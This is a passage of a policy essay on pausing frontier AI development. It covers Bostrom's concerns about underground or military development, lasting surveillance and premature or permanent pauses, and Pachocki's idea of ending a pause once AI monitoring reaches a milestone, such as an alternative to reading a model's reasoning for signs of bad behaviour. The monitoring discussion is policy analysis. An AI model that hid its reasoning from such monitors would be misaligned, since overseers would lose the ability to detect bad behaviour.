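A pause can change who makes the decision, and Bostrom lists several ways that could go badly. Developers might move their work underground or to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might shift AI from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A government might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep the system after the pause ends.

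Delay can also bring in decision makers who are more willing to use analysis. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and The Straits Times reports that some lawmakers want a Senate committee on AI policy. A study that had no audience in 2026 could find one in such a committee. Before recommending a delay, analysts should therefore ask who would be in charge when it ended, and whether anyone could check that those who promised to stop had stopped. Embedded evaluators could do this inside the companies that admit them, but not in a secret military programme.

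Bostrom also worries that pausing too early will seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, or that a temporary pause will become permanent. Clear conditions for ending the pause would help with both problems. Pachocki proposes a condition of this kind. Developers could cross the limit once their ability to monitor models had reached a concrete milestone, such as an alternative to reading a model's reasoning steps for signs of bad behaviour. Somebody still has to decide how well the alternative must work and who will judge it before companies can agree to stop.
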